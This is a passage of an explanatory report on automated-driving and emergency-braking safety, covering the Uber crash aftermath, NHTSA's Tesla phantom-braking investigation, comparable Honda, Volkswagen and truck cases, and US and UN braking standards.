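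After the crash, Uber commissioned an outside review, set up a separate safety department and hired experienced people to lead it. The NTSB thought these organisational changes could be more valuable in the long run than the new software, but Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years to put in place.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It blamed all three on the company's poor safety culture. Sumwalt called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019), which cited Reuters.

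The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Toxicology tests found enough methamphetamine in her blood to indicate impairment, but the NTSB could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. The NTSB did not include the decision to switch off City Safety in its statement of probable cause, although it concluded in a separate finding that the decision increased the risk.

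Prosecutors had to decide who was criminally responsible for the crash, not what caused it. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

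Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. At a hearing in July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee, and asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had only one job, to watch the road. Because of the plea, no jury weighed the conflicting accounts of the phones or Uber's part in the crash. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

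## Phantom braking in Tesla cars and the federal investigation

Uber limited automatic braking in its prototype because it feared false alarms. Tesla's customers experienced such false alarms on open highways, where their cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many of the complaints that NHTSA reviewed mentioned fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars didn't stop completely or leave their lanes.

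These figures cover a wide range of severity. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, about what a driver might use for a red light. Losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 metres per second squared, close to the tyres' limit. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the peak and average deceleration in 148 video clips that a review, apparently Tesla's own, had classed as false slowdowns. Those measurements would show how many of the events were harsh, but NHTSA did not include them in its closing document.

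The danger to a car behind depends mostly on how closely it is following. Suppose both cars are travelling at 70 mph and the second is half a second back, or about 16 metres. If the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds and then holds its speed, a driver behind who does nothing will hit it about 3.3 seconds after the braking begins. With a one-second gap, the collision would come after 5.7 seconds. An attentive driver can react in that time, and the Tesla's driver will often have pressed the accelerator by then. In the harshest case, the Tesla loses 20 mph in one second, and a driver half a second behind would have little more than two seconds.

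Some owners reported incidents worse than the typical one. One Pennsylvania driver told the Washington Post that his Model Y had slowed from around 70 mph to 40 about eight times since June 2021. He had stopped using cruise control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the story, *Tesla 'phantom braking' issue is focus of federal safety probe*. The Post also found that about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads, for example when an oncoming truck appeared in the distance.

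The shadows and the trucks suggest different errors. If a car brakes for a shadow, its software has detected an object that isn't there. If it brakes for an oncoming truck, the software has misjudged the truck's distance or path. But these are only the conditions that drivers noticed. People do much of their highway driving in daylight, so drivers would mention sunshine in many complaints even if it had nothing to do with the fault.

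### Cruise control and emergency braking

The investigation covered adaptive cruise control and the two driver assistance packages built on it, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). The fault lay in these features, so an owner could avoid phantom braking by leaving cruise control off while keeping emergency braking on. Turning off emergency braking would remove its protection without fixing the problem.

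Press reports often blurred this distinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the problem as a glitch in the collision warning and emergency braking systems. CBS News' *NHTSA receives over 750 complaints of Tesla vehicles braking for no reason* reported that cars had "suddenly stopped", although NHTSA later wrote that the cars had not come to a complete stop.

NHTSA (2022) initially defined the alleged defect more broadly, in a letter to Tesla of 4 May 2022, to include false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and emergency braking that failed to activate when needed. It also asked Tesla whether emergency braking had activated in each incident. Tesla's answers would help show how clearly the two kinds of braking can be distinguished, but NHTSA has published only its conclusion.

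### From radar to cameras

In mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone, a system it calls Tesla Vision. The company argued that radar caused cars to slow down unnecessarily. This is plausible, because a camera image can show that a bridge passes over the road, while many radars cannot.

However, radar measures distance directly, while software has to infer it from camera images. A shadow can look like an object in a camera image but sends back no radar echo. Specialists in vehicle perception told the Post that cameras are more prone than radar to errors about distances or an approaching billboard. Removing the radar could therefore have eliminated some false alarms and introduced others.

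NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the change, but did not say that the change caused the braking. The Post reported that phantom braking complaints about Teslas far exceeded those about other makes, most of which still used radar. But raw complaint counts don't account for how many cars each company had sold or how often their drivers used cruise control.

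The timing of the complaints also matches Tesla's removal of radar only loosely. The Post counted just 34 complaints to NHTSA in the 22 months before November 2021, when the surge began, and those months include the first few after Tesla dropped radar. Some delay is understandable, since Tesla first had to deliver the camera-only cars and owners had to decide that the braking was worth reporting.

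A better test would compare cars of the same model with and without radar. The 2021 model year probably includes both, because Tesla stopped installing radar partway through it. NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's build date and hardware version, so the agency may have had the data for this comparison, but it has not published one.

### The October 2021 recall

Shortly before the surge, some Teslas did have a fault in emergency braking, which the company described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent new firmware, the software that runs the car, to drivers testing a beta version of Full Self-Driving. Because of a flaw in the firmware, the car's two computer chips could lose contact with each other when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of them was asleep. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently,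 so they sometimes assigned other vehicles a negative velocity.

That presumably means the software registered those vehicles as moving toward the car. Suppose a Tesla is following another car at 65 mph with a steady gap of 40 metres. If the software briefly registers the other car as coming toward the Tesla at 10 mph, the gap appears to be closing at 75 mph, with a collision 1.2 seconds away. Emergency braking would be the correct response if the measurement were right.

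Owners began to report false warnings and braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it went back to older software, switched off forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, or did both. Tesla found the cause that day. On Monday, it began to send out a corrected version and switched the features back on, after some cars had gone about a day without automatic emergency braking.

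The recall, numbered 21V846, covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla could reproduce the fault on demand and trace it to one software release, whereas NHTSA never identified a single cause for the later complaints. The false braking in the recalled cars also came with a chime and a message on the display. Owners in the later investigation said that their cars slowed without warning.

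### The numbers in the investigation

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE22002, on 16 February 2022. The number of cars covered grew from an estimated 416,000 to 695,000, presumably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the investigation began.

| Date | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 (opening document) or 314 (closing document) |
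| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

NHTSA does not explain why it gave two figures for the day the investigation opened. They most likely cover different periods. According to the NHTSA opening document, the 354 complaints arrived over nine months, which means since about May 2021. The 314 are part of a trend that the agency later dated from November 2021. If the second count starts in November, the other 40 complaints would come from the preceding six months. That is close to the 34 that the Post counted for the period before November, though the Post may not have counted the same models. NHTSA may also have removed some complaints after reading them more closely.

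Tesla's own records contained many more reports. NHTSA's closing document lists 25,731 incidents from the manufacturer and, with duplicates removed, a combined total of 25,900. That total equals 3.7% of the 695,000 cars, but it probably counts reports rather than cars, because the agency had told Tesla to count repeated incidents in one car and multiple reports of one incident separately. The document gives the number of unique vehicle identification numbers as 3,547, or about 0.5% of the cars.

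If those 3,547 cars produced all 25,900 reports, they averaged about seven reports each. That would fit with the many owners who described repeated braking, but NHTSA does not make clear whether the 3,547 cars produced every report. Neither percentage measures the share of cars affected, because many drivers who notice an odd slowdown never report it.

### The 2022 updates and the fall in complaints

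Tesla released two firmware updates, 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and 2022.4.5.17 in March, to change parts of the programming that affected unexpected slowing. NHTSA counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have helped, but the complaints are poor evidence of how much.

Publicity strongly affected how many owners complained. In the two weeks after the Post's first article on phantom braking, in early February 2022, NHTSA received about 250 complaints, compared with 107 in the previous three months. The weekly rate had risen about fifteenfold, too quickly for the cars to have become that much worse. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with the October recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Complaints could therefore also decline because attention faded.

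Complaints also kept coming quickly while Tesla was distributing the updates. Between 16 February and 4 May 2022, the total rose from 354 to 758, or about 160 a month, though some of the new complaints may have described older incidents. The total rose by only 424 over the next four years. If NHTSA's annual figures count complaints made to the agency, 67 of those arrived after 2023 and about 357 arrived in the 20 months from May 2022 to the end of 2023. Complaints in those 20 months averaged about 18 a month, half the rate of the three months before the Post's article.

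This comparison suggests a real improvement, since there were also more of these cars on the road by then. But the rate kept falling for years, to fewer than four a month in 2024 and fewer than two in 2025, whereas two updates in early 2022 would more likely have caused one sharp drop. Later software may have helped too, and some owners may have got used to the braking, sold their cars or, like the Pennsylvania driver, stopped using cruise control.

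A count of false slowdowns per mile driven on cruise control, before and after each update, would distinguish between these explanations. NHTSA requested some of the data needed for this count. In its May 2022 letter, it asked for the mileage each car had covered with the features engaged. In a letter dated 30 May 2024, NHTSA (2024) asked for the expected effectiveness of each software version and a chart of affected cars by release date. Tesla may not have received the 2024 letter in this form, because it still contains placeholders for the investigator's name and email address, and NHTSA does not list it among the requests in its closing document. The agency has not published the mileage or the chart.

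### Missed hazards after the updates

If Tesla reduced false braking by raising the threshold for braking, its cars may also have become slower to brake for real obstacles. NHTSA does not describe the updates in enough detail to show whether Tesla raised the threshold or improved how the software recognises shadows.

The agency seems to have become less interested in missed braking during the investigation. It included missed emergency braking in its May 2022 definition of the defect, but left it out of both 2024 letters while keeping the three items about false warnings and unnecessary braking. The closing document gives no figures on whether the cars missed more real hazards after the updates. The drop in complaints doesn't show this either, because an owner whose car no longer slows for shadows can't tell whether it has also become less sensitive to a stopped truck.

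In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining hazards that Full Self-Driving missed in poor visibility. Four reported crashes prompted the investigation, and the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*. Tesla executives said in April that they had changed the cameras on older cars to address the problem. The case shows that Tesla's camera-based software can miss real hazards as well as brake for false ones, but it concerns glare, fog and dust, and nothing in it links the crashes to the 2022 updates.

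### Why NHTSA closed the case

NHTSA closed PE22002 on 29 June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla, and announced the decision on 2 July, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported. The agency mainly cited the large fall in incidents and "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It had identified no collisions, whereas owners of Hondas with false emergency braking had reported crashes. It also concluded that the Teslas had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

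The lack of crashes is substantial evidence that the reported events rarely end in one. If the 25,900 reports were independent, and owners reported crashes at least as readily as frights, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about one crash per 8,600 reported events, with 95% confidence. The true limit is higher because many reports came from the same cars, so they weren't fully independent. Some crashes may also have gone unrecognised. People tend to blame the driver who hits another car from behind, and that driver may never learn that the car in front braked for no reason. The Post found at least one report of an injury among the complaints it reviewed, but NHTSA's table lists no injuries for the cars it investigated.

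NHTSA said that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later. It called the events "concerning to the drivers". The 148 clips of false slowdowns show that at least some of the complaints described a real fault.

### Lawsuits in Illinois and Australia

Joshua Santiago is suing Tesla over a 2020 Model 3, which is too old to fall within NHTSA's investigation. He claims that the car gives false collision warnings and brakes suddenly when there is no risk ahead, according to Judge Georgia Alexakis's summary in *Santiago v. Tesla, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Will Have to Face a Class Claim Over 'Phantom Breaking'* (2024) reports that in November 2024 she let him pursue a consumer fraud claim on behalf of a proposed national class.

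Santiago also alleges that false collision warnings raised his Tesla insurance premium, which depends partly on how he drives. He paid $319.45 in August 2024, when he had such warnings, and $175.70 in October, when he had none, according to *Tesla Forward Collision Warning Lawsuit Survives Dismissal Motion*. If he is right, a false alarm can raise a driver's premium even when the car doesn't brake. But Alexakis dismissed the insurance claim because Santiago had not identified any advertisement that misled him. *Tesla Knocks Insurance Deception Claim From Ill. Defect Fight* (Wood, 2025) dates the ruling to 17 June 2025. Santiago's claim that Tesla concealed the defect survived, but he has yet to prove it.

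The Australian case is closer to the subject of NHTSA's investigation. According to pv magazine Australia's *Tesla hit with class action around phantom braking* (2025), the law firm JGA Saddler filed it in the Federal Court in February 2025 over Model 3 and Model Y cars built from 2021 onwards with Tesla Vision. The case also covers battery range and Tesla's promises about self-driving. Unlike NHTSA, the law firm blames automatic emergency braking, which it alleges activates abruptly when it shouldn't. In *Tesla owners in Australia join class action for phantom braking* (2025), one Model 3 owner said his car braked on a highway and a truck nearly hit it from behind. The court may therefore have to decide which system was responsible before deciding whether that system was defective.

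The Australian class action has moved slowly. In May 2026, a lawyer for the 10,000 drivers in the case complained that Tesla had produced only 2,000 documents in eight months. Judge Tom Thawley warned the company to expect "a really bad time" if it failed to cooperate, according to The Star's *Australian judge criticises Tesla for 'gobsmacking' slow progress in class action lawsuit* (2026). Tesla has said it does not mischaracterise its product. The court gave Tesla until 31 July to produce the documents and set a further hearing for 1 September, and the parties had not settled at the start of August, according to *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025). If Tesla's internal data on false slowdowns become public at trial, they could answer some of the questions NHTSA left open.

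American owners face two further obstacles. The first is that Tesla's sales contracts send disputes to private arbitration unless the buyer opts out by letter within 30 days, which most people don't know, according to Chemello (2026) in *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print*. The small number of court cases is therefore a poor guide to how many owners have a grievance. The second is that class actions are hard to sustain. In October 2026, a federal appeals court in San Francisco undid the class status of California buyers who accused Tesla of false advertising about self-driving hardware (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges objected that the buyers had not all seen the same statement. That case is not about braking and does not bind the court in Illinois, where Santiago's remaining claim concerns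 something Tesla allegedly failed to tell buyers.

### Reports from later software

Reports of phantom braking continued after the updates of early 2022. In September of that year, the owner of a 2021 Model S complained to NHTSA of repeated phantom braking at 70 to 75 mph and blamed a newer Full Self-Driving beta, version 10.69.2.2. The dealer replied that the car had performed as designed, according to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11486503* (2022). This is one unverified complaint, about a model outside the investigation. Santiago's account of false warnings in August 2024 is also an allegation, and it does not concern braking.

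NHTSA's low counts for 2025 and 2026 cover only the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, so they are weak evidence about Tesla's current cars. In 2024 the agency asked Tesla for comparison data on 2023 and 2024 models, but it closed the case without publishing any of it.

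## How regulators weigh false braking against missed braking

NHTSA's Tesla case concerned a cruise control fault that had led to no known crash, whereas Honda owners complained about emergency braking itself. The agency opened its first Honda case on 21 February 2022, five days after the Tesla one. It had 278 complaints about 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2019 Accords, a group of about 1.73 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). Drivers said that Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System had braked at random and without warning when nothing was in the way. Six of them reported a collision with minor injuries.

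In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24002, and added later models up to 2022. That brought the total to 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. With other records, including Honda's, the totals were 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Sophia and Shah, reporting for Reuters, gave a figure of 2,876 consumer complaints, which is probably the combined total without duplicates, since Honda itself knew of 1,991 reports.

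Injury incidents outnumbered crashes by about two to one, so the braking itself presumably hurt some people, for example by throwing them against their seat belts. Counting only crashes would understate the harm.

A second engineering analysis, EA25002, covers the 2019–2022 Insight and the 2019–2023 Passport, an estimated 295,125 vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints to the agency and 475 vehicles with a report from any source. Three reports allege a crash. The document's table lists three injury incidents, but its text lists two.

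In both cases, Honda replied that some customers might not have adequately understood the system and its limits. NHTSA countered that many owners said their dealer could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a system that works as designed can still produce nuisance alarms, but that explanation doesn't fit a car that brakes on an empty road.

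NHTSA does not appear to have closed either Honda case or sought a recall by early December 2026, nearly five years after the first complaints prompted an investigation.

### From complaints to a recall

NHTSA can demand a recall only after an engineering analysis, as Sophia and Shah note. Preliminary evaluations rarely end in a forced recall, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*, but manufacturers often recall vehicles voluntarily during the evaluation. The legal question is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the agency's documents on these cases give no threshold of complaints or crashes for deciding it.

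Among other things, NHTSA considers whether a model attracts more reports than similar ones. In September 2023, it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE23017, into emergency braking on 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas SUVs from 2018 and 2019. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) records that the agency closed the evaluation in December 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, but only for the 2019 model. The 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 rate was ordinary. The agency's counts work out to about 1.9 reports per thousand 2019 vehicles and 1.4 per thousand 2018 vehicles, so NHTSA pursued one model year and not the other over a difference of about a third. The 2019 case was still pending in March 2026, with no recall, according to CarComplaints' *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024).

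The result of such a comparison depends on which vehicles are compared. NHTSA is also investigating about 250,000 Daimler heavy trucks, mostly Freightliner Cascadias. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance braking system had similar rates of false braking, so comparing only those versions would have revealed nothing unusual. But trucks of the same model and year with another supplier's system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Since the trucks were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that the braking systems caused the difference, though owners may have used the trucks on different routes.

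The truck case also shows why NHTSA asks manufacturers for their records. When it opened the case in May 2023, it had 18 complaints and knew of no crashes. By October 2025, it knew of 24 crashes, 21 of them reported by the manufacturer, and one report involving a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph.

The table compares the Tesla case with the four engineering analyses. The third column counts vehicles with at least one report, as far as the agency's documents allow.

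| Vehicles | Number covered | Vehicles with a report | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 3,547 | 5.1 | 0 | Closed without a recall |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2.99 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | Upgraded |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | Upgraded |
| Volkswagen Atlas (2019) | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 | Upgraded |
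| Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | Upgraded |

Tesla had by far the highest rate of reports, yet its case was the only one NHTSA dropped. Crashes therefore seem to matter more to the agency than the frequency of reports. If the Tesla reports had led to crashes as often as those about the CR-V and Accord, there would have been about 58 crashes. The kind of braking may explain the difference, since emergency braking is usually harder than the slowing that Tesla owners described. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the Atlas case went forward with only one crash.

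A known cause can matter more than the number of reports or crashes. Tesla's October 2021 recall followed only 39 reports and no crashes, because the company could reproduce the fault and find its cause. Honda's dealers often could not reproduce the braking.

In July 2024, NHTSA sent Honda *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), asking for the speed before and after each braking event, how long and how hard the car braked, and which system triggered the braking. It also asked about nearby overpasses and construction plates, misaligned sensors, interference from other cars' radars, and whether drivers could override the braking with the accelerator without first releasing the pedal.

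NHTSA also asked Honda for the system's target false-alarm rate and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. With a reliable curve, the agency could see how many real emergencies the cars would miss if Honda raised the threshold enough to halve the false alarms.

### Hard braking by robotaxis

Two robotaxi cases ended faster, both with recalls. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, whose cars braked inappropriately hard or stopped and blocked the road. The agency gathered information from Cruise and five other operators and found that the danger from a stopped car depended heavily on its location and how easily other drivers could see it, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). NHTSA closed the case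 in August 2024, after Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 cars to update their software.

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 with a software fix, and the agency closed the investigation.

A recall costs a robotaxi company much less than it would cost Honda, because the robotaxi company owns its cars, can update them all within days, and has no customers to notify.

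### What the US standard requires

NHTSA investigates false braking in cars already on the road, but its emergency braking rule mainly addresses missed hazards and applies before cars are sold. The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, requires emergency braking to work at any speed between 6 and 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 6 and 45 mph for a pedestrian. The car must avoid any contact with the target in track tests, which go up to 62 mph for vehicles and 40 mph for pedestrians and include pedestrians in the dark.

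This is far more demanding than the voluntary pledge that carmakers have just fulfilled. Under the pledge, according to IIHS, a system needed only to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current models do much better, but NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph.

In one of the hardest tests, two cars travel at 50 mph, as little as 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at up to 0.5 g. If the following car can reach 0.9 g instantly, it must start braking within about 1.5 seconds of the lead car to avoid contact. At that moment it is still nearly 7 metres behind and closing at about 16 mph.

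The car must also pass on every run. A system that succeeds 99% of the time would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs. To have a 95% chance of passing all 50, it would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Carmakers asked for a more forgiving rule, such as five successes in seven attempts. NHTSA refused. It said its older brake standard allows repeated attempts because human test drivers vary, while the new tests don't rely on a person to press the pedal.

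The standard also prohibits a control whose only purpose is to switch off emergency braking, though the system may deactivate itself in certain situations. This keeps people protected even if a false alarm has annoyed the driver. It also makes false alarms a more serious problem, because an owner whose car brakes for shadows can no longer turn the feature off while waiting for a repair.

### Testing for false alarms on a track

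The standard includes two tests for false activation. In the first, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like the ones road crews lay across trenches. Steel reflects radar strongly, so the plate can resemble a stopped vehicle. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The car passes each test if automatic braking adds no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking from the pedal.

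The limit applies to peak deceleration, regardless of how long the braking lasts. A car that steadily lost 15 mph over three seconds would pass, although its driver might well complain. Braking at 0.4 g for half a second would fail, even though it would slow the car by only about 4 mph. Some of the milder slowdowns in the Tesla complaints would have been within the limit, even if the standard had applied to cruise control.

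The steel plate test can reveal a real weakness. When NHTSA's test centre drove a Freightliner Cascadia toward a plate, the truck braked hard, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023). This was a fault that engineers could reproduce and fix. Drivers do meet such plates at roadworks, although Daimler objected that the plate did not represent real driving.

Track tests are much less useful for rare errors. A car that brakes falsely on one in 100 runs over the test plate has a 99% chance of passing a single run and a 90% chance of passing ten. Even after ten clean runs, the true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Most false alarms also happen in other situations, such as under a particular bridge or in low sun. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 miles, a carmaker would have to drive it about 300,000 miles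 on representative roads without a false braking.

NHTSA acknowledges that its two scenarios are not comprehensive. It chose them because it believes they are the most common and they address known engineering problems. It leaves other scenarios to defect investigations, which can consider the circumstances of each case. That approach has some logic, but it means drivers discover the rare errors, and the Honda cases show how long the agency can then take to act.

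### The approach in UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152, which applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, relies more on the carmaker's evidence. The carmaker must show the approval authority that it has designed the system to minimise false warnings and avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The assessment must cover a list of everyday situations. In one, the car turns at an intersection in front of an oncoming vehicle that has stopped to make its own turn. In another, the car rounds a tight bend and briefly points straight at a stationary object just behind the guard rail, though it is not going to hit it.

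These situations test prediction, whereas the American steel plate mainly tests detection, so passing both shows more than passing only one. But a track test with a numerical limit is easier to enforce than an assessment based partly on documents, which depends on the quality of the carmaker's evidence and the authority's ability to question it.

The UN rule is also more lenient about missed braking. A carmaker can repeat a failed test run once, and up to 10% of the runs with vehicle and pedestrian targets may fail. The rule allows an off switch if the driver needs at least two deliberate actions to turn the system off and it comes back on at the next start. The tolerance for failed runs and the off switch both reduce the pressure on engineers to make the system as sensitive as possible.

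### Would the standard cause more false braking?

Carmakers argue that NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking would cause unnecessary braking. In petitions to the agency after the rule came out, Toyota wrote that at high test speeds the car must brake so early that no one can yet know what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who may step out of the way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, calculated that in one test, where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, a car must respond within 0.35 seconds. The Alliance expected rear-end crashes because a driver following behind could not react that quickly.

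The Alliance's example involves a real pedestrian, and risking a rear-end crash may be acceptable if the alternative is hitting someone. The example counts against the standard only if the same readiness to brake also causes more unnecessary stops. NHTSA replied that nobody had provided evidence of that. It called the carmakers' claims speculative and said it knew of no data on how much false braking would increase.

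However, NHTSA had no data to rule out an increase in false braking either. In its cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that false braking would stay as common as it is in current cars. It also said it believed that well-designed systems would not produce false positives. This is hard to accept, because real emergencies are so rare that even an excellent detector will produce some. Most new cars already have emergency braking, but that is weak evidence of how often a system built to much stricter requirements would brake by mistake.

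NHTSA's better argument is that the technology has improved. In IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, 10% of 2023 models avoided a stationary vehicle on every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models. In NHTSA's own 2023 tests, one car hit the target in only three scenarios, each time at about 3 mph or less. All three were among the five scenarios in which the vehicle ahead was braking. But carmakers can also improve their results in these tests by lowering the threshold for braking, so the scores alone don't show whether the sensors or software got better.

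Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 6.2 mph, partly to reduce the risk of false braking. This would barely change when a car has to brake. With braking at 9 metres per second squared, a car that may hit the target at 6.2 mph needs only about 43 centimetres less road than one that must stop, and at 62 mph it covers that distance in less than two hundredths of a second. The Alliance said road temperature can change stopping distance by 2.5 metres or more, so the allowance would offset little of that variation.

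NHTSA rejected the proposal to allow low-speed contact with pedestrians because of the injuries it would cause. The agency estimated that each year there would be 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death. It put a pedestrian's chance of a minor injury at 75% even when the impact was below 5 mph.

The Alliance also thought it unfair for NHTSA to demand more sensitive systems and then treat the resulting false alarms as defects. It compared the false alarms to injuries from early airbags, which the agency had dealt with by changing the standard instead of recalling cars. NHTSA replied that those airbags injured people because they had to inflate with great force to meet the standard, whereas nothing in the new rule requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The rule doesn't require any particular false alarm, but if cars with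 affordable sensors can't meet it without some false alarms, the Alliance's comparison will look stronger.

### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

The benefits of automatic braking are better documented than its false alarms. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by 50% and pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government found that the systems had improved, cutting rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023.

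These comparisons use real crashes, so they include the effects of bad weather, dirty sensors and inattentive drivers. IIHS found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on unlit roads at night, though most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The rear-end figures count only crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead, so they leave out those in which it brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind.

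A rough calculation suggests that such crashes are much less common than those the technology prevents. NHTSA expects the new standard to save 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen at least 24,321 injuries. With roughly 280 million cars and light trucks on American roads, that is about 87 injuries per million vehicles each year. The CR-V and Accord case had 93 reported injury incidents among 2.99 million vehicles. If those vehicles had been on the road for 4.5 years on average, the rate is about seven incidents per million vehicles each year, or about one-twelfth of the rate for injuries prevented or lessened.

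Many people never report an incident, so the true number of injuries from false braking could be several times higher. But NHTSA chose these Hondas because of complaints, and the relevant figure for the new standard is the increase in false braking, not the total. False braking would have to become much more common or more dangerous than the Honda reports suggest to outweigh the expected benefit. This supports a strict standard, but it doesn't show that two track scenarios are enough to limit false braking.

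### The proposed two-year extension

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The current deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule, although the headline of its press release says the department "extends" the mandate.

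Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". He was referring to the tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had refused to relax the standard because systems were improving quickly. Both assessments could be accurate, since a rapid gain in one test doesn't guarantee progress in harder ones, but the agency has changed its view of how much time carmakers need.

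In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and of consumer, health and safety organisations, calls the delay unnecessary. It points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply. It finds the delay especially hard to understand when the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The group opposes any weakening of the standard's requirements.

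If the standard will save 362 lives a year once every vehicle meets it, each model year that meets it will save about that many over its lifetime. Delaying the standard by two model years could therefore lead to up to about 700 more deaths, spread over the decades those vehicles are in use. The actual number would be lower, because many cars will meet much of the standard before they have to.

NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, which neither side had in 2024. The most useful data would be each model's rate of false braking per million miles, alongside its scores in the tests for missed hazards. The carmakers' warning is justified if the models that miss the fewest hazards also brake falsely most often, but if some models do well on both measures, carmakers can meet the standard without the increase in false braking they fear.

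## Reducing false alarms without losing real detections

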